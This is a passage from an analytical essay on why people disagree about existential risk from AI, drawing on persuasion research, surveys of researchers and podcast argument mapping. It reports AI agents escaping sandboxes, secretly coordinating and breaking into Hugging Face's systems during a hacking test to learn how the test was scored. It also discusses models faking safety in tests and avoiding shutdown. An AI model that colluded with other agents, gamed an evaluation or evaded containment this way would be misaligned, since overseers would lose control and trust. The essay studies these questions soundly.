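If models can pretend to be safe during testing, a clean result is much less reassuring, but a bad result is also less informative. Proponents who conclude that good behaviour proves almost nothing should be careful about treating every instance of bad behaviour as strong confirmation.

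Some people on the forum tried to settle the dispute by betting. An ordinary bet on extinction is useless to the pessimist, who can't collect if he wins, so one reader offered to pay another $1,000 up front and get $2,000 back, adjusted for the growth of world stock markets, if things were still normal at the end of 2034. The other reader was interested but busy. Such a bet would show how confident each of them is, but not which premise they disagree about.

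### The agents of July 2026

Most of the behaviour in the 2025 list came from conversations, coding tasks or invented scenarios, so critics could say that the models had done little real damage on their own. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR said their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

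To a proponent, this looks a lot like the coffee robot. Breaking in helped the agents pursue a goal, and the barriers people had set up didn't stop them. The incident also weakens the argument that existing models are harmless because they don't act independently.

A critic can accept these facts and draw a different conclusion. The agents were taking a hacking test, so breaking into a computer was less of a leap than it would have been for a model planning a holiday. Seeking an advantage on a test is also familiar from the cyclist and the Lego robot, and Barnett and colleagues had already named this kind of cheating as one of the more plausible future risks. LeCun attributes the year's incidents to leaky sandboxes, which engineers can repair. Although 700 out of 1,200 is 58%, the agents were in contact with one another, so this is closer to one large failure than to 700 separate ones.

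The response is also evidence about whether people fix such problems in time. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks, which is the kind of correction that Barnett and colleagues expect. In September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped a sandbox again. Two incidents are too few to show a trend, and both are much milder than the near miss that Bentham's Bulldog thinks would probably lead to a shutdown, so a short pause doesn't show that he is wrong. Neither Yudkowsky and Soares's theory nor the theory of human drives gives a figure for how often agents should do this at the present stage, so both sides can explain what happened in July without having predicted it.

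## What weak arguments do to an audience

Few people follow the dispute over AI risk closely enough to compare premises. Most hear the argument once or twice, often in a poor version, and then decide whether to give it more time. A poor version could put them off in several ways. They might believe a distortion of the argument, or assume a bad argument is the best anyone can offer. Hearing a bad version refuted might make them harder to persuade with a better one. They might also notice that a speaker has distorted the other side's view and trust that speaker less. Psychologists have tested most of these possibilities on subjects such as toothbrushing and charity, but have done much less work on AI.

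### Mistaking a weak argument for the best one

Suppose Maria thinks there is a 50% chance that a good argument for AI risk exists, and a proponent then gives her a bad one. She expects that a proponent would use a good argument 80% of the time if there were one, and would have to use a bad one if there weren't. Her estimate should fall from 50% to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.50), or about 17%. This is reasonable because people usually lead with their best reasons, so a bad reason from someone who ought to know better is evidence that better ones are scarce.

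Now suppose Maria reads the same bad argument in a critic's article. Even if a good version existed, a critic might pick a bad one 90% of the time because it is easier to refute. Her estimate should then barely move, to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.50), or about 47%. A weak man misleads her if she assumes the critic chose the other side's best argument and lowers her estimate to 17% instead of 47%.

These figures are invented, and they describe how a careful listener would reason. Most people may not reason that way. But if they do even roughly, a proponent's own bad arguments can do more damage than a critic's paraphrases, at least among readers who remember that critics choose which arguments to attack.

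### McGuire's vaccine

In 1961 the psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first experiment on inoculation, the idea that a weak form of an argument, met together with a rebuttal, can make people resistant to a strong form later. They had in mind a vaccine, which exposes the body to a weakened virus so that it can fight off the real one. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, describe the procedure and repeat it. It went like this:

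1. The psychologists chose truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone holds and hardly anyone hears questioned, such as that it is good to brush your teeth often.
2. Some students got an essay that raised objections to a truism and then refuted them. Others got only arguments in favour of it, or nothing at all.
3. The students rated how true the belief was on a 15-point scale.
4. A few days later, they all read a strong attack on the belief.
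5. They rated the belief again.

The inoculated students changed their minds least after the attack. Supporting arguments gave much less protection. McGuire argued that people avoid objections to their beliefs, so a truism, like a child raised in a germ-free room, has built up no resistance. Readers pay little attention to an essay supporting a truism because its point seems obvious. Reading an objection, even a refuted one, makes them realise that the belief needs defending.

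McGuire then asked whether a refutation protects people only against the objections it refutes. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), he gave 168 students at the University of Illinois passages on health and told them it was a test of analytical thinking. One belief was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. Some students read a refutation of the objections that annual visits would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation. They then read an attack that either developed those two objections or raised new ones, such as the claim that annual visits would turn people into hypochondriacs. The table gives average belief at the end of the session, across four health topics.

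| What the students read | Belief, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments, then attack | 10.54 |
| Refuted objections, then attack with the same objections | 12.16 |
| Refuted objections, then attack with new objections | 9.96 |
| Refuted objections and supporting arguments, then attack with new objections | 11.25 |

Refutation protected students almost completely against objections they had already met, but it made practically no difference against new ones unless the students also had supporting arguments. McGuire cites other experiments in which refutation alone gave some protection against new objections, though less than against old ones.

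A critic who attacks a straw man similarly shows his readers a weak objection to what most of them presumably already believe, that machines won't wipe us out, along with its refutation. If the weak objection is that robots will come to hate us, McGuire's figures suggest that readers will resist a stronger version of the same argument. They might still find Russell's coffee robot persuasive, since it is a different argument, but they have to recognise the difference. Someone who mistakes it for the Terminator scenario may apply the old refutation even though it doesn't address Russell's argument. McGuire's students read clearly distinct objections, so his results can't show how often people make that mistake.

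Proponents can do the same thing to their own followers. If they present critics as people who think AI will never improve, and refute that, their followers may feel ready for objections they have never heard. Giving followers only supporting arguments may also leave them overconfident. The students who read only such arguments were the most confident group before any attack, at 13.48, but afterwards they were barely more confident than the students who had read no defence.

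### How large the effect is

The replication used two truisms, that antibiotics have been very important to mankind and that investing in education is important. The attack came two to seven days after the first essay. Averaged over both topics, belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.22 among those who had read nothing beforehand and 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments.

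Some of that advantage arose because the inoculated students were already slightly less sure of the truisms before the attack, perhaps because they had just read objections to them. They finished only 0.60 points above the students who had read nothing. The result also varied by topic. On education, inoculated students lost 1.74 points and untreated students lost 3.04. On antibiotics, they lost 1.06 and 1.40, a difference that could be due to chance. Fransen and colleagues had reused antibiotics essays that were more than 60 years old, and suggest that these may no longer have been very credible.

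They also report a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which pooled many inoculation studies but had to leave out McGuire's own because he reported too few statistics. Its effect sizes, measured as Cohen's *f*, are about 0.21 for inoculation compared with no treatment and 0.11 compared with supporting arguments. For two groups of equal size, doubling *f* gives the gap between their averages in standard deviations, so the gaps are roughly 0.42 and 0.22. If resistance follows a bell curve, the average inoculated person resists better than about 66% of people who read nothing. Inoculation helps, but many inoculated people still change their minds.

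Both experiments depended on participants nearly all agreeing with the truisms beforehand. Fransen and colleagues did not invite back 188 students who had scored below 10 on either truism in the first part. In a pilot test, none of McGuire and Papageorgis's original truisms reached an average of 13, the level that counted as a truism in 1961. People may simply hear more disagreement than they used to. The comparison to a germ-free room fits less settled beliefs less well, because people are more likely to have heard arguments against them.

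### When a straw man works

A straw man might also persuade people directly, even if they never hear a later argument. The best-known experiment on this is by Bizer, Kozak and Holterman (2009). According to *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026), they asked people to choose between two invented candidates for public office based on the candidates' statements. In some versions, one candidate's statement included a straw man. They told some participants that the election was in their own state and others that it was in a distant one.

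Across the whole sample, the straw man made no difference. It helped the candidate among people who thought the election was far away, but had no effect on those who thought it was their own. It also worked better on people with a high need for structure, who like to settle on an opinion quickly. Bizer, Kozak and Holterman concluded that a straw man appeals most to people who aren't inclined to think hard about what they read.

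That fits older work on persuasion. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Effect of persuasive arguments on attitude under various experimental conditions*, shows the results of a 1981 study by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman. The strength of the arguments influenced people more than their source did when the issue mattered to them personally, and less when it didn't.

A person can read about AI risk as if it had little personal relevance, much as they would read about an election three states away, even though human extinction would affect everyone. If people read it this way, the evil-robot paraphrase should affect casual readers more than it affects a civil servant who has to draft a bill. But nobody in these experiments was reading about AI, and a distant election is only roughly comparable to a catastrophe that seems distant.

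### Whether listeners notice

Wording can make a straw man easier to notice. In experiments in French, Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald found that people accepted a straw man more readily when it distorted a speaker's argument than when it distorted the position the argument was meant to support. A position, such as opposition to a new road, is probably easier to remember than the exact reasons for it. Schumann and colleagues later found that people accepted a straw man less readily when it included the word *puisque* ("since"), which presents what follows as something the other person has already said. The word may have prompted people to check whether the other person had said it. Across these studies, people also agreed less with straw men than with comparable fair messages.

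Younis tested whether using a straw man hurts the speaker who uses it. In each of three experiments, 200 people read six short exchanges about where to donate money. An exchange might compare a charity with low overheads to one with high overheads that does more good per dollar. Speaker A gave two arguments for the first charity. Speaker B then restated those arguments accurately, misrepresented them, or ignored them, and gave the same argument for the second charity in all three versions. Each experiment measured a different outcome on seven-point scales.

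| Rating of speaker B | Misrepresentation compared with accurate restatement | Misrepresentation compared with no restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| Reasonableness | −0.74 | −0.67 |
| Agreement and persuasiveness | −0.15 (could be chance) | +0.03 (could be chance) |

People thought less of a speaker who misrepresented the other side, but they found the speaker's own argument about as persuasive as before. There was also no clear difference in which charity they said they would choose. This is reasonable, because a dishonest summary of the other side's case doesn't make the speaker's own case any worse. Younis had also expected people to trust a speaker more for restating the other side accurately than for not restating it at all, but they did not.

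The readers could easily have noticed the distortion because they had just read A's actual words. In a separate test, 81 people rated the misrepresentations 2.54 out of 7 for accuracy, against 4.88 for the fair versions. Someone who first meets the AI argument in a critic's article has no original to compare it with, so she can't tell that it has been distorted. The loss of trust that Younis measured is therefore likely among readers who already know the subject, but a distorted paraphrase might not reduce other readers' trust in the writer.

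Speaker B misstated A's arguments and moved on to his own without ever attacking the distorted version. A newspaper critic normally does attack the straw man, and that attack may be what persuades people. All the exchanges were also about charity, and Younis suggests testing more polarizing topics, where people are more likely to reason from their ideology.

### Five hundred people and a song about AI

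In 2024, while writing up ten arguments for existential risk from AI, Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran a poll to find out whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four rounds of polling with about 570 Americans in all, 500 of them in the main round. Grace calls it a "small and scrappy poll" without careful analysis or error checking.

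Each person estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. In the first round, each argument had counterarguments listed below it. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them, and 12 didn't change them. If the 28 who changed their estimates had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this lopsided would come up about once in 80 tries. Many of those who lowered their estimates also said they had found the argument fairly compelling.

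Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in two later rounds, including the main one, and estimates rose overall. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered theirs and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose slightly, by about 1.3 percentage points. Roughly 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, and a gap of that size would happen by chance about once in 14 tries.

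Adding counterarguments reversed the direction of the change. This can be reasonable, since someone who has already heard that AI might be dangerous has good reason to worry less after hearing a new objection. One reader of the post, who called the reversal "embarrassing (as a human)", usefully suggested adding a reply to each counterargument to see whether the effect disappears. If it does, people may have been reacting to the mere presence of an objection, or to who had the last word.

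The poll's counterarguments rebutted the real arguments. Nobody read a distorted version, so the poll can't show how a straw man affects readers. It shows at most that a short rebuttal can outweigh a short argument, and even this rests on comparing 40 people in one round with different people in later rounds.

The main round also included a control. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It ranked third from bottom at raising people's estimates of extinction risk and third from top for being compelling. Grace took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from random noise. A milder explanation is that some people were rating how believable the text was. AI probably will contribute a lot to music, so people could reasonably find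 that claim convincing without changing their estimates.

Other answers are harder to make sense of. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. The answer format also affected the results. People who chose from buttons gave much lower estimates than people who typed a number or used a slider, perhaps because buttons marked "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. People who used a slider changed their answers more often, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice.

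The argument from expert opinion did worst. Proponents use it constantly in public, so this result would matter if it held up. Participants read that experts give substantial credence, for example 5%, to human extinction. But the participants' own average estimate was already 24%, and their median was 11%. Another reader of AI Impacts' post guessed that people had moved towards the experts' figure, which meant lowering their estimates in most cases. If that is right, the argument worked as evidence and failed only to alarm people, and it might have raised estimates in an audience that started at 1%.

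The arguments that raised estimates most were about people with terrible aims, about dangerous tools, and about events moving too fast for anyone to control. Arguments about hostile or indifferent new agents, including the core argument, came next. But with eleven texts and 500 people, only about 45 people read each text. If 20% of them raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, that is 9 people against 7, so two or three different answers could change much of the ranking.

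The estimates make it harder to apply McGuire's results to AI. A person who gives a one in nine chance of catastrophe doesn't treat human survival as a truism, and has probably heard it questioned. For many Americans, then, an attack on a straw man may be less like a first vaccination than like one more opinion in a familiar argument. People who have never thought about AI are closer to McGuire's students, but we can't tell from Grace and Young's poll how many of them there are.

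Hoes and Gilardi's much larger experiments suggest that even headlines about extinction can raise concern a little, but they didn't compare a short version of the argument with a fuller or a distorted one.

### The Munk Debate

Proponents and critics sometimes cite the audience vote at a June 2023 debate in Toronto as evidence of which side persuades people. The debate, part of the Canadian Munk Debates series, was on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. According to the organisers, support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% after it, so LeCun and Mitchell won under the series' usual rule, by which the side that gains votes wins.

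The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote afterwards. A change of three points is therefore very hard to interpret, because the two votes may have drawn different mixes of people. Suppose 1,000 people voted at the start, 670 for the motion and 330 against, and nobody changed their mind. If 70% of the supporters and 80% of the opponents then voted again, the second result would be 469 to 264, or 64% in favour, down from 67%. Opponents might easily have been that much keener to vote if they felt their side had done well.

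Even an accurate count would not show how the misstatements affected the audience. In one evening, the audience heard good arguments, bad arguments, paraphrases and replies from four people with different manners, and no second audience heard the same debate without the distortions. A net change of three points could also hide many people changing their minds in both directions.

An experiment could separate these things fairly easily. One group would read a rebuttal of the argument that proponents actually make, a second would read an equally long and confident rebuttal of the evil-robot version, and a third would read about something else. A few days later, all three would read the full argument and rate the likelihood of a catastrophe. If the second group rated it lower than the third did, the straw man would have inoculated them against the argument. Comparing the first group with the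 third would show whether a rebuttal of the real argument does the same. The groups would have to be large. Fransen and colleagues calculated that they needed 326 people in each group to detect the smaller of the two effects in the meta-analysis, about seven times as many as read each argument in the AI Impacts poll.

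## What experts know of the argument and where they disagree

An AI researcher who rejects the argument may have found a flaw in it, or may have heard only the version with evil robots. Proponents often suspect the latter. The suspicion is convenient for them because they can attribute an expert's doubt to poor communication, but it could still be correct, since people can work on machine learning without reading Bostrom.

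### A survey of 111 experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to measure what experts know. Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied, about 10%, rated their knowledge of four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

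Of the experts surveyed, 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had at most heard of it. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the term. At least 37% had heard of it, and probably more, because the 63% includes people who recognised only the name.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", which roughly means fitting a model by reducing its average error on the training data, though most of them probably do this regularly. 51% agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI, so some people who didn't know the term for this idea must have believed something like it.

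That statement is itself a poor version of the argument. Bostrom avoided the word "drive", and a proponent who thinks an AI would avoid shutdown only to finish its task could reasonably disagree that a drive would emerge spontaneously. The table gives average agreement with some of Field's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" here means AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

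| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

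The three groups agree most closely on the statement about drives and are far apart on whether people could switch off a badly behaved AI. Most academics and industry researchers also accept that catastrophic risks deserve some concern. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that these risks deserve concern and 43% agreed that other people exaggerate the risk, so at least a fifth probably hold both views.

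### Why familiarity and worry go together

People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in familiarity statistically account for only about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in opinion. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting its premises.

But the sample includes safety researchers, who know the term from their work and, in many cases, chose that work because they were worried. A few of them could produce the whole correlation. Field's percentages for each occupation fit a total of 86 people, which would mean eight safety researchers. If those eight average 3.5 for familiarity, on a scale from 0 to 4, the other 78 average 1, and each group has roughly the opinion in the first row of the table, a realistic spread of answers gives a correlation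 of about −0.23 across all 86 people. This holds even if familiarity makes no difference to opinion within either group. The two familiarity averages are invented, though they roughly fit the survey's percentages. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show whether they account for it, but the paper doesn't give that figure.

Interest also affects what other researchers read. Those who find the argument plausible will read more about it, while those who quickly decide it is silly will stop and never learn the vocabulary. Homeopaths know the terminology of homeopathy much better than chemists do, but that doesn't suggest chemists would accept homeopathy if they studied it more.

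A critic could use the survey to make the opposite argument against proponents, but it would be just as weak. The safety researchers knew slightly less than their colleagues about the harder machine-learning terms, so the critic could say that people worry about AI because they don't understand how it works.

Field suggests that the gap in knowledge exists because the public often hears "cartoonish versions" of the argument, such as *The Terminator*, while few people discuss the technical literature. This is plausible, but the survey doesn't test it, because it measured whether people knew certain terms, not which version of the argument they had in mind. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. The answer doesn't show whether this person thought proponents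 actually claim this. A better survey would have researchers write out the argument in their own words before saying whether they accept it.

### Five minutes with Russell

Field also ran a small experiment in which each person rated the same nine statements before and after reading one of four short passages. The passages were Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, and a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

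Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing of the four. Their concern rose a little overall, but none of the passages had a statistically significant effect. This is some evidence against the idea that experts doubt the argument only because they have never seen a good version.

This lack of change counts only slightly against the idea that a better explanation would win experts over, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. In a simple comparison of two groups that size, a passage would have to shift opinion by about one point on the five-point scale to have an 80% chance of a significant result. A single excerpt would rarely move anyone that far, though comparing each person's answers before and after can detect smaller shifts. Field thinks the lack of change supports the idea of two settled worldviews, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable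 agent, and adds that people may be defensive. But the result would look much the same if people were open-minded and the reading was too short to persuade them.

### Ninety-seven conversations

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, made a longer attempt, interviewing 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, the project's web page, Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. In each interview, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, Gates set out two arguments and asked whether they seemed valid. The first was that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, and that this is dangerous too.

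Gates explained the second with the example of an AI that runs a company. The AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. It needs their approval, and they want a one-page memo, so it leaves out some of what they would want to know. Gates made clear that nobody had given this AI a survival instinct. So the researchers were responding to something close to Bostrom's argument, although Gates's phrase "will have an incentive" is less cautious than Bostrom's wording.

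Fifty-five people called the first argument valid at some point in the interview, while 40 never did. For the second argument, the numbers were 55 and 36. At least 18 people called the first argument both valid and invalid in the same interview, which suggests that many were working out their view as they spoke.

Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Even so, of the 55 who accepted the first argument, which is the field's central claim, 30 had never heard of alignment. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reports a weak but fairly consistent relationship between having heard of the field and sympathy for its arguments. Field's survey found much the same, and neither result shows whether familiarity leads to sympathy or sympathy to familiarity.

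The most common reasons researchers gave for rejecting the second argument were that developers wouldn't give a system an objective that produced such incentives, and that people or other AI systems would oversee it. LeCun made much the same objections to Russell's coffee robot. These objections address the argument itself, so a weak version of it can't fully explain why these researchers disagree.

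Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new in their work because of it. An hour of conversation may therefore have a lasting effect that a five-minute reading can't. But the question didn't cover which way their beliefs had changed, and people who had not accepted the first argument were more likely to report a lasting effect. Some of them may have ended up with clearer reasons for doubt.

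Gates also found that the researchers who accepted both arguments had published more highly cited work on average and tended to be at higher-ranked universities. This makes it harder to dismiss worried researchers as not understanding the technology. But Gates made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, so some of the patterns may be due to chance.

In a comment on LessWrong, Gates also said that very few people replied to the invitation and that this had biased the sample towards friendly people. Such people may hesitate to call an interviewer's argument invalid. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, though, which should have kept enthusiasts from volunteering in large numbers.

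Researchers can also accept an argument but spend little time on it. Ananya Karanam of University College London reports that AI researchers in another survey were far more engaged with the effects of present systems than with existential risk, though a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI in future.

### Sceptics who had heard it before

Effective altruists are a useful comparison because their movement has promoted the argument for years. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022) reports interviews with 22 of them about why they think the risk is implausible or gets too much attention. Lukas Trötzmüller sought out skeptics through Reddit, Slack and Facebook, so the interviews don't measure how common these views are, but they do give examples of doubts held by people familiar with the argument. Only 10% had spent less than ten hours reading, thinking or talking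 about AI safety, and 40% had spent at least a hundred.

Some of what they said does miss the argument. One person expected a superintelligence to have enough wisdom to value human life, which assumes that intelligence brings good goals with it. Another took the paperclip story literally and objected that there is no scientific account of how a machine would turn matter into processing power. Before the interviews, Trötzmüller had talked casually with other effective altruists who relied on points that had already been convincingly refuted and had stopped thinking about the subject without coming across the reply.

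Others understood the argument and rejected it. One used the term "instrumental convergence" and said it would be no problem if developers wrote the objective properly, for example by ruling out the gathering of resources. Another argued that taking over the world is hard because it takes time and money and powerful organisations would resist. A third said that an AI will avoid shutdown only if its training teaches it that shutdown affects its goal, and that developers can leave the possibility of shutdown out of the training. This is a good point about a program that learns by playing games against itself, but it is weaker for a language model, whose training text includes a great deal about people switching machines off.

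Several experts complained about how proponents make their case. One said that everything came "by way of analogy", and asked for technical detail instead of more short stories by Yudkowsky. In the comments, a reader replied that the most rigorous works, such as Carlsmith's report and Bostrom's book, aren't the ones people share most, but conceded that sceptics might not read a report of more than 100 pages. If so, these sceptics got the weak version of the argument from proponents, not from critics.

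Another commenter, who used to be sceptical, had read about both orthogonality and instrumental convergence and didn't disagree with either. But neither had felt convincing, because the danger seemed to depend on how machine learning works in practice. This reader was missing a premise about training, which neither thesis includes, so a clearer statement of the two theses would not have helped.

### Where podcast guests part ways

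Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, look at people who have certainly thought about the subject, or at least talked about it at length. They analysed 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026, whose guests include many leading proponents and critics. Language models did most of the work, in four steps:

1. They summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
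2. They broke the summaries into conclusions and premises. They labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a value judgement or a definition, and added premises that the guest seemed to rely on without stating them.
3. They compared every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one, and kept the pairs that one person could not consistently hold.
4. They looked for the premises that clashed, and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were settled.

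At each step two models worked independently, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

The models identified 1,943 conclusions about all kinds of AI risk, and 76% of them relied on at least one unstated premise. For example, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The models added his unstated premise that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim, which a proponent would want to dispute. Guests nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but they left unstated about a third of their causal claims and more than 40% of their value judgements.

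Nearly everyone leaves out steps in conversation, so the 76% isn't a measure of bad reasoning. It also depends on what the models marked as missing, and the guests had no chance to reject the premises the models added.

On existential risk, the models compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. The table shows which kinds of premise the disagreements stemmed from. The expected share is how often each kind would appear if people disagreed about each kind in proportion to how often they used it.

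| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions (the remainder) | about 4% | about 5.5% |

Guests cited current facts more than anything else, but disagreed about them only half as often as one would expect. They mostly disagreed about what AI will do and what would cause it. The Forecasting Research Institute organised a long exchange between opposing experts, and Koçak and colleagues say its results were similar.

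This is encouraging, because evidence can in principle settle causal claims and forecasts. It also fits the argument, since most of its premises are claims of these kinds. But the figure for values is low partly because hardly anyone favours extinction. The third step probably lowers it further. Someone can consistently believe that AI might kill everyone and that present harms should get funding first, so the models would tend to discard disputes about priorities, which are partly about values.

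Koçak and colleagues also grouped the causal stories that each side told. The most common story among the pessimists, told by 12 guests, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that have no place for people. Among the optimists, ten guests said that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Only six arguments relied on the claim that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is a product of human design, not evolution. Zador and LeCun made that reply famous, but most of the optimists on this programme made other arguments.

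### LeCun and Yampolskiy compared

LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, appeared on separate episodes of the podcast. LeCun concluded that the catastrophic risks are overstated and people can manage them by developing AI gradually and finding countermeasures. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, any more than they can build a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven disagreements between them and classed three as roots.

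| Kind | LeCun | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually, through slightly smarter systems | AI will keep improving, eventually modify itself, and come into contact with malicious people |
| Causal claim | Many groups will build AI, so good systems can fight rogue ones | An existential failure allows no second chance |
| Current fact | Every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures | An existential failure allows no second chance |

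The other four depend on the forecast. If AI improves slowly enough, developers can add guardrails as they go, starting with systems about as clever as a cat. LeCun compares this to jet engines, which engineers made safe over decades without any general theory of safety. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that permanent safety would need extremely complex software to run without a bug for a hundred years or more, and that a system that can rewrite itself could invalidate any guarantee of its safety.

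The side-by-side comparison is useful, but its three roots of disagreement overlap. Yampolskiy's claim about second chances appears under both the second and third, which are largely one dispute about whether the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover. The two forecasts don't clearly conflict either, because AI could improve gradually and still end up modifying itself.

LeCun's view that the risk is manageable may not contradict Yampolskiy's view that safety can't be guaranteed for ever. If the chance of losing control were 0.1% a year, LeCun might call that manageable, while Yampolskiy could point out that it comes to nearly 10% over a century. They would then be disagreeing about how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a question of values. Koçak and colleagues, however, say that the two men's values don't clash, because both regard extinction as unacceptable.

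Eight of LeCun's 15 premises don't appear in any of the seven disagreements, and two of those eight are aimed at weak versions of the argument. One is that social species have a built-in desire to dominate and that people have no good reason to put it into machines. The other is that "doomers" expect one machine to take over in a single sudden event. Yampolskiy doesn't mention a desire to dominate, and the systems he describes "keep improving" instead of arriving all at once. So an expert can repeat a weak version of the argument and, in the same interview, raise several objections that do apply to the real one. Explaining the argument better to LeCun would remove those two premises but not his main objections.

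Human checks covered only part of the method. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they compared the arguments with the models' summaries, not with the original interviews. Koçak and colleagues had also revised the method after the students criticised an earlier batch from the same 30 summaries. They report how often the models agreed with one another about which premises clash, but they report no similar human check of that step. The percentages also come from guests on a single programme, who all spoke to the same host and are more prominent and more practised at arguing than Field's respondents.

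In most of these comparisons, the people also never discussed the claims with each other. In a real conversation, LeCun could have asked whether Yampolskiy would accept less than a permanent guarantee, and Yampolskiy could have asked which countermeasure would work after human extinction.

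## How misstatement affects who keeps talking

Someone who hears a silly version of an argument may decide that the people making it aren't worth talking to, and someone who finds their own view caricatured may decide the same about whoever caricatured it. When enough people drop out of the conversation this way, each side hears mostly from people who already agree with it.

### Eight reasons not to listen

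In *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* (2019), the AI researcher David Krueger tried to explain why so many of his colleagues dismissed existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, which he took seriously. He thought most of them had never considered the argument, and that they might be right not to. Nobody can examine every alarming claim, so people use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide which ones deserve their time. These rules keep people from wasting time on flat-earth theory, and at first glance the argument for AI risk fails at least eight of them. The table shortens Krueger's eight and adds a version of each that an informed critic could defend.

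| Krueger's version | A stronger version |
|---|---|
| Only outsiders such as Elon Musk worry about this | Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects |
| Alarmists about technology have always been wrong | Most such predictions fail, so a new one needs unusually good evidence |
| Nobody can say how it would happen | Proponents say much more about an AI's goals than about how it would defeat people |
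| It comes from science fiction | A vivid story can make an event seem likelier than the evidence does |
| Nobody can test it | Research without quick feedback can go wrong for years before anyone notices |
| It is too extreme | Extreme outcomes are rare, so estimates should start low |
| The systems I train are dumb | People who work with AI daily see failures that demonstrations hide |
| It is too far off | Safety work may be wasted if nobody knows what the systems will look like |

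Krueger explained below the list that he wrote his versions from the point of view of someone who had barely encountered the arguments. He added that many of these reactions rest on misunderstandings.

When another user copied the post to the Effective Altruism Forum, Geoffrey Irving, who has led a safety team at DeepMind, complained that Krueger had written some of the heuristics as "intentional strawmen". Krueger knew, for example, that some experts were worried. Irving wrote that this kind of post "mostly just alienates me from wanting to engage in these discussions". He worked on AI safety himself, so he was defending people he disagreed with.

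Irving also explained how one list could leave safety researchers and critics seeing no reason to talk to each other. Safety researchers would read eight bad objections and feel confirmed in their view. Critics would notice that some of the objections could be put much better, and would feel confirmed in theirs.

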